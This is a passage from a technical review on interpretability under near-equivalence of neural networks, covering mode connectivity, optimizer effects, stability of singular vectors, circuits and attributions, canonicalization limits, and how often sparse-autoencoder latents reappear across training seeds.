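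The maps inside heads also mattered. Leaving them out raised the vision transformer's barrier from 0.82 to 1.48. For the smaller Pythia model, leaving out the value–output maps doubled the barrier to 0.37, but leaving out the query–key maps did not change it, possibly because Pythia uses rotary encoding.

Size alone doesn't determine whether two models connect. The barrier was low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but much higher for OLMo models with 7 billion.

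Tran and colleagues were more pessimistic. When they retrained only the first attention layer from different seeds, the networks connected reliably after alignment. In a set of small models, reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the loss barrier, and aligning the insides of the heads as well left about 7% to 12%. But when they retrained all the attention and feed-forward layers, they found connectivity only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or large text collections. They suggest that the loss landscapes of large models may be too complex for connectivity. However, they used only weights for alignment, and Li and Shen's results show that weight matching can do badly at that scale.

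### What a wider family costs an interpreter

Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream is 1 for French text and the second is 0. Rotating the pair by 45° changes (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). The network still computes the same function, and one direction in the stream still marks French text, but no single coordinate does. If we treat networks that differ by a rotation as equivalent, "coordinate 1 detects French" isn't true of all of them. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) recommends reporting only quantities that rotation preserves, such as the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. If we also allow the overall rescaling, lengths can change but their ratios don't.

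General invertible maps don't preserve angles. One such map sends (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. So the similarity of two value vectors inside a head depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, although what the head writes to the residual stream does not. Rescaling affects interpretations less, because each unit keeps its identity and only comparisons of how strongly units respond become meaningless.

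A transformation of the weights that preserves a network's function can still change how the network trains. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard optimizer treats all these rewritten versions of a transformer alike. Two networks that agree on every input can come to differ if training continues. Training may also favour some coordinates over others, so individual coordinates could be meaningful in trained networks even though the function alone doesn't distinguish them.

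### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Some transformations preserve the function only approximately, or only on the inputs a layer actually receives. Networks designed to have no permutation symmetry make these easier to study. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) introduced W-asymmetric networks, which freeze some of each unit's incoming weights at constant values. The choice of frozen weights differs from unit to unit. In one small ResNet, this reduced the number of trainable weights from 272,474 to 230,024. Bürgin and colleagues write the weights of such a layer as

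F + D ⊙ W,

where W holds the trainable weights, D has a 0 for each frozen weight and a 1 elsewhere, F holds the constants, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The constants belong to the architecture, so every seed has the same ones. Two units can't simply trade places, because their frozen weights stay behind.

Many such networks don't connect without alignment, though we might expect them to. To explain why, Bürgin and colleagues consider each unit's effective function class, which is the set of functions the unit can compute on the inputs it receives. The realization cost of a function is the smallest norm of trainable weights with which the unit can compute it, and is infinite if the unit can't compute it. Neurons are identifiable when independent training runs assign the same features to the same units. Training tends to favour small weights, so a feature should end up in the same unit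 each time if its realization cost is high in the other units.

Their two-neuron example has four inputs that depend on only two numbers, a and b:

(a, εa, b, εb), with ε between 0 and 1.

Unit 1 can use only the first and fourth inputs, and unit 2 only the second and third, because their other weights are frozen at zero. Suppose one unit must compute ReLU(a) and the other ReLU(b). Unit 1 can read a from the first input with a weight of 1, but to read b it has to use the fourth input with a weight of 1/ε. Unit 2 can read b with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 1/ε to read a. The figures below are sums of squared weights.

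| ε | Unit 1 computes a, unit 2 computes b | Unit 1 computes b, unit 2 computes a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | 2 | Impossible |

When ε is 0.1, training should nearly always produce the assignment with the lower penalty. When ε is 1, both assignments have the same penalty, so different seeds may produce different ones. Let the correct output be ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and let networks A and B use opposite assignments. Both fit the data perfectly, yet averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero everywhere, because the outgoing weights 1 and −1 cancel. A and B also aren't exactly equivalent, since on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), which never occurs in the data, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

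Real inputs often behave like the case where ε is 1. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, for example, so a unit with no access to one pixel can recover most of that pixel's information from its neighbours. If inputs vary in only k directions, a unit needs only enough trainable weights to respond to those k. Many units can then compute the same functions about as easily, so swapping their roles gives many nearly equivalent solutions, even though the architecture has no exact permutation symmetry.

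The effect of freezing depends on coherence, which measures how much of the inputs' variation lies in single coordinates. Coherence is highest when a few coordinates carry most of the variation, as when ε is near 0. Bürgin and colleagues prove that when coherence is low and the frozen positions are random, the positions alone make little difference to the costs.

Large frozen constants work better. They give each unit a different starting function, and a unit needs large trainable weights to move away from it. But the constants must differ in directions along which the inputs vary. If the inputs vary in k directions, the guaranteed gap between the starting functions of m units includes the factor m^(−2/k). For 64 units, this factor is 1/64 when the inputs vary in two directions and 0.77 when they vary in 32.

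### Tests of neuron identifiability

Bürgin and colleagues trained standard and asymmetric networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the frozen weights were all zero, W-asymmetric perceptrons had a high barrier without alignment, and activation matching lowered it about as well as it did for ordinary perceptrons, which also had a high barrier. When the frozen weights were large random constants, the perceptrons connected without alignment, and the ResNets did so to some degree. As the constants grew, leaving the units in their original order became almost as good as the best pairing activation matching could find, while random pairings remained much worse. So when the barrier between these networks is low, there is also direct evidence that units in the same position respond alike.

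They then varied the number of directions in an artificial dataset while keeping the frozen weights large. Averaging two networks lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points with two directions, 15.7 with eight and 6.1 with 32. Each figure is a mean over only two pairs of networks, but the trend is in the predicted direction. In another test they set the frozen weights to zero and copied two values into varying numbers of input positions. The networks connected when each value occupied one position (high coherence), but had a high barrier between them when each occupied many.

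Fixing units' roles with large constants makes some features easier for a unit to represent and others harder, which limits what the layer can learn with weights of a given size. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where the trainable part of a two-layer ReLU network stays small compared with its constants, the network remains close to one with random, untrained features and can't approximate certain functions well. An interpreter could use such an architecture to keep unit labels stable across seeds, but might end up studying a network that has learned less than an ordinary one.

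### AdamW and Muon

The choice of optimizer also affects which solutions training finds. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, a newer one that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. With weight decay, AdamW limits the largest single weight in its final solutions, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each matrix.

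For sufficiently wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they prove that the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a connected set, though the paths may be curved. Whether the AdamW and Muon sets touch depends on the data and the amount of weight decay. They also construct a dataset for a network with only two hidden units on which any path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least 1/2, while two solutions from the same optimizer connect at zero loss after their hidden units are reordered.

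Their experiments with small GPT-2 models showed no such separation. They aligned the models with the rotation-based method described above and allowed the path between them to bend once. For pairs trained with the same optimizer, the barriers, averaged over five seeds, fell from 0.18–0.45 on straight lines to 0.01–0.06 on bent paths. A bent path is weaker evidence of similarity than a straight one because training chooses the network at the bend.

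Bent paths also connected AdamW and Muon models, but the weights changed considerably along them. Zhang and colleagues tracked the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which is low when a few directions dominate. On one path, it rose from 60.6 at the AdamW end to 139.9 at the Muon end, while the loss at the points they reported stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. With a tolerance of 0.1 in loss, all those networks would count as the same, even though their singular values differ and neither reordering nor rotation can change a matrix's singular values. Ito and colleagues' finding that singular values barely differ between seeds may therefore not extend to networks trained with different optimizers.

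The networks along these paths also behaved differently on text from a dataset that neither original model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss along part of the path was lower than a linear interpolation between the two original models' losses.

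## What makes a description stable under near-equivalence

A description can stay the same under an exact symmetry and still differ widely between nearly equivalent networks. For example, reordering a network's units never changes its stable rank, but along Zhang and colleagues' path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the stable rank more than doubled while the loss barely changed.

### Invariance and stability

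A description is invariant if it is identical for any two exactly equivalent networks. It is stable if small differences between networks change it only a little. To make stability precise, we need one measure d of how far apart two networks are and another, D, of how far apart their descriptions are. The description is stable if there is a constant K, not too large, such that

D(description of A, description of B) ≤ K · d(A, B).

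With K = 2, for example, networks that are 0.01 apart have descriptions at most 0.02 apart.

An invariant description can still be unstable. For example, we could describe a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by naming the input that affects the output more. This description is invariant because it depends only on the function the network computes. But if network A has weights (1.001, 1) and network B has weights (1, 1.001), the description is "input 1" for A and "input 2" for B, even though their outputs never differ by more than 0.002 on inputs between −1 and 1.

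A description can be stable under small weight changes without being invariant to reordering the units. For example, the first incoming weight of unit 17 can't change by more than the weights as a whole do, but reordering the units can replace it with a different number. If we instead measure the distance between two networks after the best possible alignment of their units, reordered copies are at distance zero, so a stable description has to be the same for all of them.

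### Close in weights, outputs or barrier

Whether a description is stable depends on which kind of closeness we mean:

| Description | Close weights | Close outputs | Low barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Output on one chosen input | Stable if weights are bounded | Stable | Unstable |
| Average loss | Stable if weights are bounded | Stable | Stable |

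Reordering a layer's units leaves its singular values unchanged, but positive rescaling can change them. In the network that outputs w₂w₁x, the settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but the first layer's only singular value is 1 in the first setting and 100 in the second. Singular values can also change along a line with no loss barrier. When the target is always zero, the line from (1, 0) to (0, 0) has no barrier, yet the first layer's singular value falls from 1 to 0.

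A low barrier also gives little information about any single output. For example, the networks x₁ and x₂ and every blend of them agree on training inputs of the form (t, t), but disagree on (1, 0). A low barrier constrains the average loss more, because the mean version of the barrier is always at least half the gap between the two end losses.

Bounded weights matter because large weights magnify small changes. If w₂ is 1,000, raising w₁ by 0.001 raises the output on x = 1 by 1.

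Closeness in weights is the most useful kind of closeness for someone interpreting networks, but networks trained from different seeds don't have it. When Ito and colleagues aligned ResNet20s, weight matching reduced the distance between the networks' weights by only 7%.

### Singular values move no more than the weights

Weyl's inequality, a standard result about matrices, guarantees that singular values are stable under changes to the weights. If sᵢ is the i-th largest singular value, then

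|sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B)| ≤ ‖A − B‖,

where the right-hand side is the spectral norm of the difference, the most that A − B can stretch a vector of length 1. So K is 1. For the largest singular value, the reason is simple: it is the most that the matrix itself can stretch such a vector, and adding a matrix that stretches nothing by more than 0.01 can't change this maximum by more than 0.01.

The similarity of singular values across seeds is an observed regularity of training, and changing the optimizer can break it. The inequality doesn't explain this similarity, because aligned networks are too far apart for the bound to constrain their singular values much.

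### Singular vectors can turn sharply

Singular vectors come with no such guarantee. Consider two layers with these weights:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1.01, 0 | 1.005, 0.005 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 0.005, 1.005 |
| Singular values | 1.01 and 1 | 1.01 and 1 |
| Leading direction | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The difference between the layers has a spectral norm of about 0.007, and the two layers have exactly the same singular values. But their leading directions, the input patterns that each layer amplifies most, differ by 45°. An interpreter would report that A responds most to the first input alone and that B responds most to an equal mix of the two inputs.

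The Davis–Kahan theorem explains how this can happen. For symmetric matrices like these, the angle θ between the leading directions satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖A − B‖ / gap,

where the gap is the difference between A's largest singular value and B's second largest. Here that is 0.00707 / 0.01 = 0.707, which is exactly the sine of 45°. If A's largest singular value were 2 instead of 1.01, the same change to the weights would turn the leading direction by only about 0.3°.

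When two singular values are nearly tied, it is safer to report the plane their directions span. In a larger layer whose other singular values were much smaller, this plane would barely move. The score R that Ito and colleagues use has a similar advantage, because it compares every direction in one network with every direction in the other. Layers A and B get a perfect score of 1. But their version for strong directions includes only those with singular values at least 0.3 times the largest, so a direction with a ratio of 0.301 in one network can be excluded in another where its ratio is 0.299.

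### A circuit with a cut-off

Circuits often depend on the same kind of cut-off. Suppose an interpreter keeps every edge with an attribution score of at least 0.100, where the score estimates how much the edge affects the output. An edge that scores 0.101 in network A and 0.099 in network B belongs only to A's circuit. If that edge is the only link between two parts of A's circuit, B's circuit splits in two.

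A straight line joins any two weight settings, so a yes-or-no description that is true of one network and false of another must switch somewhere on the line between them. Whatever cut-off is chosen, networks just on either side of the switch are almost identical but get opposite answers. The practical question is how often real networks and edges lie near the switch.

Near-ties may be common. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, scored the edges of language models' attribution graphs once per prompt, then pruned each graph with nine pairs of cut-offs. Any two circuits from the same graph shared, on average, only about a third of the edges that appeared in either, even though only the cut-offs differed. However, Parekh chose the cut-offs to remove different parts of the graph, so a small shift in one cut-off would change the circuit less.

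The scores used to select circuits also vary from input to input, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces unstable circuits to this variation. Researchers average the scores over a limited dataset, then turn them into a yes-or-no selection. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Still, the results aren't arbitrary. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits of a fixed size produced by different reasonable choices of method had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

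### Explanations across a Rashomon set

Statisticians have studied a similar problem since 2001, when Leo Breiman described the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. A Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's, so its members are nearly equivalent in loss. Most of this research concerns attributions, which score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction.

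Apicella and colleagues compared attributions between pairs of networks from the same pool of 100. For inputs where both networks predicted the same class, they measured how far the two lists of most relevant features overlapped. On both image datasets, the overlap hardly changed when the accuracy tolerance shrank from 3 percentage points to 0.1, whereas it should approach 100% if closeness in accuracy made attributions stable. Four attribution methods gave similar trends. So a stricter accuracy tolerance doesn't make these attributions agree, although differing attributions alone don't prove that the networks compute differently.

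The disagreement gives whoever chooses the model some control over the explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures this control by finding the feature that appears in the top k for the largest share of near-optimal models. The measure is 0 if that share is 100% and approaches 1 if no feature is consistently in the top k. When it is close to 1, a dishonest analyst can find an accurate model to support almost any story about which features matter.

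### Replacing yes-or-no answers with degrees

The simplest fix is to report the edges' scores instead of which edges were selected. The score of the edge above then changes from 0.101 to 0.099, and no edge enters or leaves the circuit.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone. In one model, replacing the activations of four neurons was enough to make it prefer "Simba". The preference shifted gradually as more neurons were replaced, which a yes-or-no answer can hide.

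Replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. A single network can therefore support several equally good versions of the claim "these neurons produce the answer". A list of each neuron's separate effect is more informative, since a scaled sum of these effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets.

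Using degrees instead of a cut-off makes a description stable only if the score itself is stable. The entries of a singular vector involve no cut-off, yet they changed from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

### Reporting only what the whole class shares

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose making only statements that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. They trained five perceptrons on data in which inputs x₁ and x₂ had symmetric roles. For one chosen example, x₂ received a larger attribution than x₁ in four networks, and x₁ received the larger attribution in the fifth, which was the second most accurate. In all five, x₁ and x₂ both received larger attributions than x₃, so Laberge and colleagues report only that and do not rank x₁ against x₂.

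The cost is that fewer statements survive as the tolerance grows. For linear and additive models, the attribution of a feature ranges over

value in the best model ± c√(extra loss allowed),

where c depends on the feature and the data. If the value is 3 and c is 2, all the models agree that the attribution is positive until the extra loss reaches 2.25. In a study of house prices, the best model clearly attributed part of one house's low price to its lack of a garage. Other models within a small tolerance disagreed about the sign, so the researchers left that statement out.

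A statement is either in the consensus or not, and a slightly larger tolerance can remove it by admitting one model that disagrees. Laberge and colleagues therefore look for a tolerance at which a small increase removes few statements. The Rashomon set also depends on the training data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that earlier measures of importance over a Rashomon set changed under reasonable changes to the data, and uses many resampled datasets to make them more stable.

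Nobody can check the whole set for neural networks. Laberge and colleagues' exact methods cover linear and additive models, kernel regression and random forests. For neural networks, researchers have to train a sample, and agreement within the sample overstates agreement across the set. If 10% of the networks in a class violate a statement, five randomly chosen networks will all satisfy it 59% of the time.

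Parekh applies the same idea to choices of method, keeping only the edges that survive every pruning. These consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the combined circuits. Transferring their activations from one prompt to another moved the output 57% as far as transferring those of the combined circuits, compared with 20% for randomly chosen nodes. A small core can therefore produce much of the effect, but a good deal of it is still missing.

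### Averaging over the class

Averaging keeps more information than consensus, but it changes what the description is about. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. Suppose one good model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one feature above the other, so a ranking that is both will be wrong about one of the models.

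The argument also applies to any yes-or-no description whose correct answer differs between members of the class. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

Their solution is to average the attributions from many models and report a tie where two features are interchangeable. The number of models required is about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²,

where Δ is the true gap between two features' importance and σ is how much the gap varies between models. If σ is 1, a gap of 0.5 requires 11 models and a gap of 0.1 requires 271. With too few models, the average can suggest an order that isn't there. Averaging Laberge and colleagues' five networks gave 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁, although the two inputs had symmetric roles.

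An average may also describe none of the networks. If one network uses only x₁ and another uses only x₂, the average attribution is half to each input, which describes an ensemble of the two but neither network alone. Averaging facts about hidden units also requires aligning the networks first, so any error in pairing the units affects the average.

### Choosing a standard version

Another repair is to convert every network into a standard version, called a canonical representative, and describe only that. For instance, we could sort hidden units by their first incoming weight. All reorderings of a network then give the same sorted list, so "the first unit" becomes an invariant description. But it isn't stable:

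| | Units before sorting | Units after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1.00, 5), (1.01, −5) | (1.00, 5), (1.01, −5) |
| Network B | (1.01, 5), (1.00, −5) | (1.00, −5), (1.01, 5) |

The two networks' weights are 0.014 apart before sorting and about 14 apart afterwards.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) shows that for sets of at least two points with at least two coordinates each, every rule for choosing a standard order is discontinuous somewhere. The weights of units in a single hidden layer have the same structure as these sets, so a better ordering rule would not remove the discontinuity.

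An example with two units shows why. They start with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the rule calls the one at (1, 0) "first". If both rotate slowly through half a turn around the origin, they never meet, so a rule without jumps has to keep the label on the same unit, which ends at (−1, 0). But the units now occupy the same positions as at the start, so the rule must also call the one at (1, 0) "first", which is a contradiction. If each unit had only one weight, the two couldn't trade places without meeting, which is why sorting works for single numbers.

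Dym and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations when there are at least as many vectors as dimensions. Choosing a standard orientation for a transformer's residual stream has the same problem. Aligning every network to a reference does too, because a tiny change can switch which of two nearly tied pairings is chosen.

They avoid the jumps by averaging over several orders, each with a weight that falls to zero as the order becomes ambiguous. In a test on handwritten digits turned into clouds of 100 points, a classifier that used a single sorted order reached 85.6% accuracy, and two versions that averaged over 25 sampled orders reached 88.4% and 88.7%. Averaging works well for computing an output, but an interpreter who wants to name a unit gets a blend of several candidates.

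*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Before training starts, its approach fixes which concepts exist and how the model calculates attributions, so different runs share them even though their weights differ. This doesn't help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

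### Function or mechanism

These difficulties suggest that interpreters should expect stability only from function-level descriptions, which depend on a network's outputs and not on how it computes them. This can be proved when closeness is measured by outputs. Two networks that compute the same function are then at distance zero, so any stable description must be identical for both and can depend only on the function.

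Even within one network, the mechanism may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit. Two candidate algorithms also passed a test in which changing a step of the algorithm had to have the same effect as changing the matching activations. One pragmatic response they discuss is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, and to stop asking for a unique one.

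But describing only the function a network computes doesn't guarantee stability. The description that named the more influential input depended only on the function, and it still flipped. Slopes, which many attribution methods use, can be even less stable. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

Interpreters also need claims about mechanism because they can't test every input. If they already suspect that an image classifier relies on a planted cue, such as Lubana and colleagues' box, they can confirm it by testing outputs alone. But they have to look inside the network to find a cue they don't suspect, or to remove the reliance on a cue by editing particular units.

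A coarse description of the mechanism may be more stable than a list of parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Pythia language models over 300 billion tokens of training, in which individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. It also cites networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), where small changes to the training settings or starting weights could produce a different algorithm. In that case a faithful description should change, because the mechanism has changed. For latents and circuits, it is also necessary to distinguish a change in the network from a change in the description alone, as discussed in "Whether sparse-autoencoder features carry over between aligned networks" and "Whether circuits carry over between aligned networks".

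## Whether sparse-autoencoder features carry over between aligned networks

Each sparse autoencoder is trained separately from its own random starting weights. If an autoencoder trained on network A and another trained on an aligned network B learn different latents, the difference may come from the networks or from the autoencoders' training. Starting with networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons helps, because then only the autoencoders can differ.

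### Moving an autoencoder to a reordered network

Suppose B is an exact reordering of A, so that the activations in one layer satisfy x_B = Px_A on every input. As noted earlier, replacing the encoder's weights W_enc with W_enc Pᵀ then leaves every latent unchanged, because Pᵀ cancels P:

σ(W_enc Pᵀ · Px_A + b_enc) = σ(W_enc x_A + b_enc).

The encoder's bias b_enc stays the same, because it has one entry per latent, not one per unit. The decoder's weights W_dec and bias b_dec become PW_dec and Pb_dec. This reorders the reconstruction in the same way as the activations, so its error has the same length as in A. The result also holds for top-k autoencoders, which set all but the k largest latents on each input to zero.

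The same derivation works for rotations of a transformer's residual stream, with a rotation matrix in place of P. With positive rescaling, the encoder can divide out the scaling, so the latents don't change, but the reconstruction error now gives more weight to units with larger activations. The autoencoder that reconstructs A best may therefore not be the one that reconstructs B best.

Training an autoencoder also gives matching results on reordered networks if B's autoencoder starts from a reordered copy of the initial weights used for A's and is trained on the same examples in the same order. Standard optimizers such as SGD and Adam apply the same rule to every weight, so each training step for B is the reordered version of the step for A. If B's autoencoder starts from fresh random weights instead, the latents may not match, even though the two networks compute the same function.

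### When the activations match only approximately

For networks that are only nearly the same, put B's activations into A's order and write them as x_A + e, where e is the remaining error on that input. If wᵢ is latent i's row in the encoder, the input to that latent changes by wᵢ · e, and

|wᵢ · e| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖ ‖e‖.

The ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so the latent's activation changes by no more than this. A latent can switch on or off only if its input in A was within ‖wᵢ‖ ‖e‖ of zero. For two latents i and j, the gap between their inputs changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ‖e‖, so they can swap order in a top-k ranking only if the gap in A was smaller than that.

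In an example with two units and four latents, A's activations are (1.0, 0.5) and B's are (0.6, 0.9), which become (0.9, 0.6) in A's order. The error e is (−0.1, 0.1), with length 0.14. All four encoder rows have length 1, so no latent's input can change by more than 0.14.

| Latent | Encoder row | Bias | Input in A | Input in B | With ReLU | With top k, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Switches off | Off in both |
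| 2 | (0, 1) | −0.55 | −0.05 | 0.05 | Switches on | Off in both |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1.10 | 1.08 | On in both | Drops from 1.10 to 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.10 | On in both | Rises from 0 to 1.10 |

With the ReLU, the latents that switch were barely active, whereas with top k, a change of 0.02 in the inputs of latents 3 and 4 replaces one strongly active latent with another. If their decoder directions are as close as their encoder rows, which have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the reconstruction hardly changes, but an interpreter who has labelled the latents will report a different feature. Latents in JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, can change just as abruptly.

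The bound is useful only if e is small, and for typical aligned networks it may not be. If two paired units have the same mean and variance and a correlation of ρ, the average squared difference between them is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance. At the correlation of 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues found typical of aligned units, this is 1.2 times the variance, which is worse than the error of 1.0 times the variance from always guessing the unit's mean. For the error to fall to 10% of the variance, the correlation would have to be 0.95.

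Individual latents may do better than this suggests. The error e affects latent i only through wᵢ · e, so the latent carries over if its encoder row points in a direction in which the two networks agree, even when their individual units agree poorly. In a layer with 768 units, an e in a random direction would typically shift the latent by about 1/28 of the bound, but the errors between two networks aren't random. If B doesn't represent a feature at all, e points along that feature's direction whenever the feature is present.

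### Autoencoders trained twice on the same network

Independently trained autoencoders differ in the features they learn even when they are trained on the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

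They paired the latents by linear assignment, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, which is a loose match in two dimensions but a close one in the 768 dimensions of Pythia's layer, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The average similarity was 0.72 among latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed, and 0.33 among the others. Because 0.72 is barely above the 0.7 threshold, a stricter threshold would probably reject many latents in the first group and so lower the shared fraction.

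The matching rule can matter as well as the threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a strict measure like Paulo and Belrose's and a lenient one, which counts a latent as matched if any decoder direction in the other autoencoder has a similarity above 0.7. Published figures vary widely even at the same threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents in top-k autoencoders had a match at 0.7 across seeds, when both latents had to be each other's nearest neighbour. The models and training also differed from Paulo and Belrose's, so the matching rule may explain little of the difference between their results.

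In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, more training raised the overlap, while adding latents or letting more of them be active at once lowered it. Training nine autoencoders with different seeds still didn't produce a complete list of features, since about 35% of the latents in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these unshared latents still look meaningful, so a clear label is no sign that a latent will reappear in another autoencoder. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written explanation of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned of the first latent.

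Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing when another autoencoder had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

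| Type | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Latents that almost always reappear | Latents that almost never reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

"Almost always" means in at least 95% of the other runs, and "almost never" means in at most 5%. Raising the similarity threshold moved latents from the stable group to the unstable one for every type of autoencoder, but didn't change which types were more stable. The most stable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. In top-k autoencoders, about 8% of latents were still unstable after longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

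Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents lie mostly in a lower-dimensional region of activation space that is much the same for every seed, so they aren't simply noise. For example, if many features lie in one plane, many different sets of a few directions can cover it, and each training run may produce a different set.

They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared almost every time, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way. Where it applies, an interpreter would do better to report the plane than the individual latents, as with singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal.

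The network also depends less on the unstable latents. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

### When two latents count as the same feature

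These figures all depend on comparing directions, which is only one way to compare latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity:

- **Decoder similarity** is the cosine between the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction.
- **Activation similarity** is high when two latents are active on the same inputs and in the same proportions. It is the average product of their activations, divided by the root mean square of each.
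- **Causal similarity** compares how the network's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ completely, even between autoencoders that reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose two autoencoders each have one latent for French text and one for German text, and all four latents add the same direction d. The French latent in one autoencoder and the German latent in the other have a decoder similarity of 1 but an activation similarity of 0, because they are never active together.

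Conversely, two latents can have equal activations on every input but perpendicular directions. Suppose every network activation has the form (z, z), with z positive, and both autoencoders use one latent to add (z, 0) and another to add (0, z). The first latent of one autoencoder and the second latent of the other then form such a pair.

Causal similarity depends on the rest of the network. If the remaining layers act as a single linear map J, then

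causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between Jdᵢ and Jdⱼ,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions. Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, whatever their directions. Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output if J maps them to the same place. Real networks aren't linear, so for them this is an approximation that works best when each latent's contribution is small.

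*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested how often latents with similar directions also have similar effects. Li trained autoencoders from five seeds on layers of two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired latents by their decoder directions. For each pair, Li removed each latent's contribution in turn and ran the rest of the encoder. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the output was at most half the size of the first change.

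Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of latents. None passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, or when the second autoencoder's decoder directions stayed random, so the passes weren't due to chance.

A formula in the same paper helps to show why a similarity threshold of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose. Let c be the decoder similarity of two latents, a their activation similarity, and r the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The squared difference between their contributions to the layer, relative to the first latent's, is

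1 + r² − 2rca.

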